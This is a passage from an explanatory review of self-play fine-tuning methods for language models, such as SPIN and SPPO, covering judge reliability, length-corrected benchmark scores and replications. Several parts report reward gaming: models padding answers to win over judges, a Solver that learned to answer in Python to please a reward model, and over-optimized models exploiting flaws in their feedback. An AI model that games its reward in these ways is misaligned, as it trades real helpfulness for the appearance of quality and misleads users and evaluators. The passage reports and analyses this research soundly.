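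PairRM has only 0.4 billion parameters and could not write answers as good as Llama-3-8B's, so SPPO shows that a judge can improve a model much more capable than itself. But judging is a narrower task than writing, and PairRM does it well for its size. In LLM-Blender's tests, it agreed with human judgements on MT-Bench answers 59% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4, 54% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat, and 34% for random guessing. LLM-Blender attributes PairRM's accuracy to its design and to the quality and quantity of its preference data, which GPT-4 helped produce.

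PairRM also accepts at most 412 tokens of each answer, or roughly 300 words, so it cannot properly assess the end of a longer answer.

### Confident verdicts on near-identical answers

SPPO turns PairRM's probabilities into training targets, so it matters whether a *P* of 0.9 means a clear win. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested this by comparing PairRM's confidence with the similarity of the two answers, which they measured with an embedding model. Such a model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two answers that mean the same thing should be nearly tied, but PairRM often strongly favored one even when their similarity was above 0.9 (the maximum is 1). Two other embedding models gave the same pattern.

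Their remedy, S-SPPO, moves the target towards a tie as the similarity *S* rises:

$$P_{\mathrm{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-S)\left(P-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If PairRM gives an answer a win rate of 0.9 and the similarity is 0.95, the new win rate is 0.52, and the initial training signal is one twentieth as strong. A second term in the loss keeps the model's internal representations of the two answers apart, because the weaker signal might otherwise let them merge.

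With the same judge, S-SPPO raised the length-controlled win rate from SPPO's 28.53% to 30.84% for Mistral and from 38.77% to 40.95% for Llama. Chen, Zhu and colleagues say the Mistral figure doubles the starting model's, but they compare it with the raw win rate of 14.72%, not the length-controlled rate of 17.11%. They also tested each part of the method separately, using a different GPT-4 Turbo judge that gives higher scores overall. Correcting the win rates for overconfidence raised Llama's score from SPPO's 44.79% to 46.16%, more than the second term did alone (45.20%), and using both raised it to 47.46%.

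Other benchmarks suggest that SPPO's later rounds can do some harm. With Llama, its score on MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, fell from 8.01 after the first round to 7.93 after the third. Its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended questions, fell from 31.0 to 29.8. S-SPPO's scores rose over the same rounds, to 8.22 and 31.5. SPPO's declines weaken Wu and colleagues' claim that it improves more consistently across benchmarks than iterative DPO and IPO. But Chen, Zhu and colleagues overstate the 1.2-point drop on Arena-Hard when they call it "a severe performance collapse".

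Answers with similar wording can still differ in quality. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ by only a minus sign that makes one of them wrong, and an embedding model may represent them almost identically. Some of PairRM's confident verdicts on similar answers could therefore be correct. Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this risk in mathematics and programming, but argue that S-SPPO can only weaken the training signal in such cases, not reverse it. On GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics, S-SPPO scored 78.9% with Llama and SPPO scored 78.2%, so the correction did not visibly hurt performance.

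## Do the benchmark gains hold up when others test them?

The benchmarks used to test SPIN and SPPO might reward something other than better answers, such as longer ones, or other groups might get smaller gains from the same training. Answer length matters mainly for SPPO, whose headline results come from AlpacaEval 2.0, while Chen and colleagues did not rely on AlpacaEval for SPIN.

### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

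AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a judge to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the judge tends to favour longer answers. Some longer answers are better because they cover more of the question, but extra paragraphs can also make an answer look thorough while adding little.

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. It comes from a logistic regression on the judge's choices, which in simplified form is

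$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(q + b\,d + c_x).$$

Here *q* is the tested model's general strength relative to GPT-4 Turbo, *d* measures how much longer its answer is, *b* is the strength of the judge's length bias, and $c_x$ allows for the difficulty of prompt *x*. Setting *d* to zero removes the effect of length, and averaging the resulting win probabilities over all prompts gives the corrected score. If $q + c_x$ is −0.6 and extra length adds 0.5, the model's predicted chance of winning is 48%. Without the length term, it falls to 35%.

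The correction can also raise a score. Wu and colleagues list a raw win rate of 15.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and a corrected rate of 30.2%, presumably because its answers are short. But the correction adjusts only for length, so a model can still inflate its score by learning other features that such judges rate highly, like a confident tone.

### How much of SPPO's gain survives the correction?

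The table gives SPPO's win rates in per cent and the average length of its answers in characters, as Wu and colleagues report them.

| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, start | 14.72 | 17.11 | 1,676 |
| Round 1 | 23.51 | 24.79 | 1,855 |
| Round 2 | 27.62 | 26.89 | 2,019 |
| Round 3 | 31.02 | 28.53 | 2,163 |
| Llama-3-8B, start | 22.57 | 22.92 | 1,899 |
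| Round 1 | 31.74 | 31.73 | 1,962 |
| Round 2 | 35.98 | 35.15 | 2,021 |
| Round 3 | 39.85 | 38.77 | 2,066 |

Most of the gain remains after correcting for answer length. Mistral's raw win rate rose by 16.3 points and its corrected rate by 11.4, or 70% as much. Llama's raw rate rose by 17.3 points and its corrected rate by 15.9, or 92% as much. It makes sense that the correction reduced Mistral's gain more, since Mistral's answers grew by 29% and Llama's by only 9%. Length mattered most in Mistral's last two rounds, when the raw rate rose by 7.5 points and the corrected rate by half as much.

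In the same experiments, iterative IPO's second-round gain in raw win rate came from length alone. The rate rose from 20.77% to 23.38% as the average answer grew from 1,693 to 2,660 characters, but the length-corrected win rate fell. Length can't explain SPPO's lead over iterative DPO in the third round, because the DPO model's answers were slightly longer.

Wu and colleagues also estimated each answer's win rate from two answers instead of five. Mistral's third-round answers then averaged 1,961 characters, about 200 fewer than in the main run. The raw win rate was 2.8 points lower, but the length-corrected rate was almost the same, at 28.26%. Much of SPPO's benefit therefore doesn't depend on longer answers.

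Some of that benefit is available without training. When the original Mistral model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and PairRM chose the best, the corrected win rate rose from 17.11% to 22.45%, nearly half of SPPO's gain. The chosen answers were also shorter than the model's usual ones. SPPO's practical advantage is that the trained model needs to write only one answer per prompt, without PairRM.

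The gains are much smaller on tests with answer keys, where padding an answer doesn't help. After three rounds, Mistral's Open LLM Leaderboard average rose from 65.74 to 66.40 and Llama's from 68.37 to 70.29. More than half of Llama's rise came from TruthfulQA, and its GSM8K score fell by a point. Mistral's MT-Bench score rose only from 7.51 to 7.59. SPPO trains a model to win pairwise comparisons, and it helps most on benchmarks that use them. On Arena-Hard, where a GPT-4 judge again compares pairs of answers, Mistral's score rose from 12.6 to 23.3.

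### What the benchmarks leave out

An aligned model should also refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and the Open LLM Leaderboard score models on useful or correct answers, and none is designed to test refusals. A model could improve on all three while becoming more willing to help with harmful requests. TruthfulQA covers one part of honesty, but the benchmarks mostly measure helpfulness and ability. Wang and colleagues ran safety comparisons on their own self-play method, but not on SPIN or SPPO.

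### NVIDIA's test of SPIN

*NeMo-Aligner* reports a modified rerun of SPIN that scored 7.04 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.78 in the SPIN paper by Chen and colleagues. The rerun was not an exact replication, which would have used the same starting model, data, code and settings.

The NVIDIA team trained for one iteration and one pass over the data, and used the AdamW optimizer instead of RMSProp. They list two other differences that probably had no effect. They didn't carry over answers from the previous iteration, but they ran only one iteration, so there were none to carry over. They also used 50,000 dialogues rather than all 200,000, but so did Chen and colleagues. They don't list the most important difference, which is that they started from Mistral-7B itself rather than from a model that had already been through SFT. Their run therefore tested SPIN as a replacement for SFT, while Chen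 and colleagues used it after SFT.

The table compares their MT-Bench scores with those from the SPIN and Zephyr papers. All these models derive from Mistral-7B and were trained on UltraChat.

| Training | Chen and colleagues | Tunstall and colleagues | *NeMo-Aligner* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.94 | 6.64 | 6.77 |
| SPIN | 6.78 | – | 7.04 |
| SFT, then DPO | – | 7.34 | 7.60 |

The size of SPIN's gain depends heavily on which SFT score is the baseline. SPIN's score of 6.78 is 0.84 above the paper's own baseline, but only 0.14 above Tunstall and colleagues' and 0.01 above NVIDIA's. Chen and colleagues were right to use their own baseline, since a fair comparison needs the same starting model and test conditions. But the three SFT scores differ by almost as much as SPIN's whole gain, so their starting model may have scored unusually low. The length of SFT, the prompt format or the version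 of the GPT-4 judge could have affected its score.

In NVIDIA's own results, SPIN beat SFT by 0.27. The gain is modest but probably more than noise, since *NeMo-Aligner* treats a difference of 0.11 in another experiment as within the benchmark's noise. It is also encouraging because the SFT model had three passes over its data and SPIN had at most one.

The comparisons with DPO are less favourable to SPIN. NVIDIA's DPO model scored 0.56 higher than its SPIN model, and Tunstall and colleagues' DPO model also scored higher than the original SPIN model. These results are compatible with SPIN's win over DPO on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but they show that the win depends on the benchmark. DPO also had the advantage of a full SFT stage and GPT-4's ratings in NVIDIA's comparison.

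### The algorithm and the official code

Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, point out that SPIN's official code differs from the algorithm in the SPIN paper. The algorithm takes all its bad examples from the latest model, but from the second iteration on, the code takes half of them from the model before it. Chen and colleagues describe this mixing in their account of the experiments, but their theorems are about the simpler algorithm.

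The mixing seems to matter. Alami and colleagues tested it on a variant of SPIN that also keeps the model close to its original version. Over three iterations with mixing, the average on the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 46.65 to 47.19 and then 47.60. When only the latest model supplied the bad examples, the average stayed almost flat, at 46.63, 46.57 and 46.69. Both setups used the same number of training pairs, so the benefit did not come from more data.

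These differences are small, and they come from a modified rerun on a much smaller model, Gemma-2B. Alami and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, using a technique called LoRA that takes less computation. Their experiment is weak evidence about whether SPIN's original five-point gain would reappear, but it suggests that anyone who codes SPIN directly from the stated algorithm may get worse results.

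### Does SPIN's training signal vanish?

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* argues that SPIN runs out of training signal. If the model's answer to a prompt is identical to the dataset's, the two log-ratios in the loss cancel. The loss is then log 2 for every possible model, so it can't guide training.

This argument is strongest when the two answers match word for word. If they differ but come from the same distribution, Chen and colleagues' proof implies that the model should not change. But real training uses a limited number of answers, and once the true differences are small, the model may start fitting differences that are due to chance.

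The paper also finds a mismatch between the score SPIN gives an answer and how likely the model is to write it. SPIN scores an answer by how much its probability has risen since the previous iteration. In the second iteration, the dataset's answer had a higher score but a lower probability in nearly half of the examples.

T-SPIN, the paper's alternative, adds a third answer, $y_0$, from the original model, and minimises

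$$\ell\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_\theta(y'|x)}\right) + \beta\,\ell\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{p_\theta(y'|x)}{p_\theta(y_0|x)}\right).$$

The first term of the loss makes the dataset's answer more likely than the current model's, and the second makes the current model's answer more likely than the original model's. The second comparison can still guide training after the first has weakened. The loss also uses probabilities directly, without a reference model.

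To compare the methods, the T-SPIN team retrained SPIN on 50,000 UltraChat dialogues, using both the SPIN paper's starting model and Mistral-7B without SFT. The table gives average scores on ten tests, including GSM8K and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions such as a minimum word count.

| Starting model and method | Start | Iteration 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
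| SFT model, SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| SFT model, T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
| Mistral-7B, SPIN | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| Mistral-7B, T-SPIN | 42.51 | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | 45.02 |

SPIN raised the SFT model's score by at most 2.6 points, and the score then fell. It barely changed the score of Mistral-7B, although NVIDIA's run had started from the same model and reached 7.04 on MT-Bench. The two results are compatible, since learning to hold a conversation can raise an MT-Bench score a lot without adding much knowledge or mathematical skill.

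The SFT results are a bigger problem for SPIN because they weaken Chen and colleagues' most convincing evidence, that SPIN helped where further SFT did not. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports that SFT on all 200,000 dialogues raised the same starting model to 42.01, higher than any SPIN iteration. Two passes of SFT on only 50,000 dialogues reached 40.65, below SPIN's best score but above the scores of its first two iterations.

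Some of the gain from both SFT and SPIN could come from the model learning a new prompt format, which has little to do with either method. The T-SPIN team used a generic prompt template, and the starting model may have been trained with a different one. The starting model scored only 2.76% on IFEval, while Mistral-7B, which had no SFT, scored 23.63%. Nearly all of SFT's improvement was on GSM8K and IFEval, where the format of an answer can affect the score.

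This was the closest of the three SPIN reruns to the original, but it wasn't an exact replication. Each iteration used only the latest model's answers, without the mixing that Alami and colleagues found helpful, which may partly explain the decline after the third iteration. The T-SPIN team also had a competing method to promote, and researchers often tune their own method more carefully than a rival's.

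### SPPO beyond three rounds

SPPO limits how far the model moves from the previous round's version, but it has no explicit penalty for moving away from the original. After several rounds, the model may write answers unlike any that PairRM can judge reliably. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for distance from the original model. Its best version for Mistral combines two forms of Kullback–Leibler divergence. One discourages answers that the original model would rarely give, and the other discourages abandoning answers that it often gave.

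The penalty raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 28.5% to 35.4%, and Llama's from 38.77% to 43.66%. Gu co-wrote the paper, so this is not an outside test. These comparisons use SPPO's published scores, but Tang and colleagues also retrained SPPO on Mistral with its default settings and extended it to nine rounds. The best result was 29.17%, in round three, with answers averaging 2,051 characters.

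This retraining is the closest here to an exact replication of either method, and it supports the original result. It also gives a slightly fairer measure of the new method's advantage, 6.3 points instead of 6.9. Even 6.3 may be too high, because Tang and colleagues tuned the type and strength of their penalty for each model but left SPPO at its defaults.

SPPO's win rate declined after the third round. Wu and colleagues had written that SPPO "has not resulted in over-optimization against the preference model", which was a fair conclusion from three rounds. Tang and colleagues think over-optimization explains the later decline. According to a plain-language summary of *RSPO* on the ICML conference website, a model pushed too far may exploit flaws in its feedback instead of becoming more helpful. Self-play of this kind does improve a model, but the gains don't continue indefinitely with more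 rounds.

### Self-play without a set of prompts

SPIN and SPPO both need people or other models to supply prompts. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba et al., 2025) removes that requirement. Its method takes the idea of training without new data further, but it is not a test of SPIN or SPPO.

One language model writes instructions as the Challenger and several answers to each instruction as the Solver. A separate reward model scores the answers. Training favours answers that score above the average for their instruction, and instructions with a low average score. The Challenger therefore learns to write harder instructions as the Solver improves. A penalty for moving away from the original model discourages meaningless instructions.

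This game degenerated in some early experiments. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, even when code clearly didn't help. Kuba and colleagues therefore had the original language model rate each exchange on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the instruction was clear and the answer useful, and added the rating to both players' rewards.

They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on AlpacaEval prompts. Ties counted separately, so the original model's win rate against itself was about a third. Self-play raised the win rate to 40.6%, almost the same as the 40.9% from ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing dataset. Self-play after the reinforcement learning raised it to 43.1%. Results improved greatly on open-ended conversational questions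 but declined on some other chatbot queries.

"Data-free" describes only this last stage of training. The starting model had already learned to follow instructions, and the rewards came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that other researchers had trained on preference data curated by people and AI systems. When training instead used the reward model that had rewarded Python answers, higher rewards did not lead to better AlpacaEval scores. Kuba and colleagues accept that the quality of the reward model's judgements limits the method when answers can't be checked objectively.
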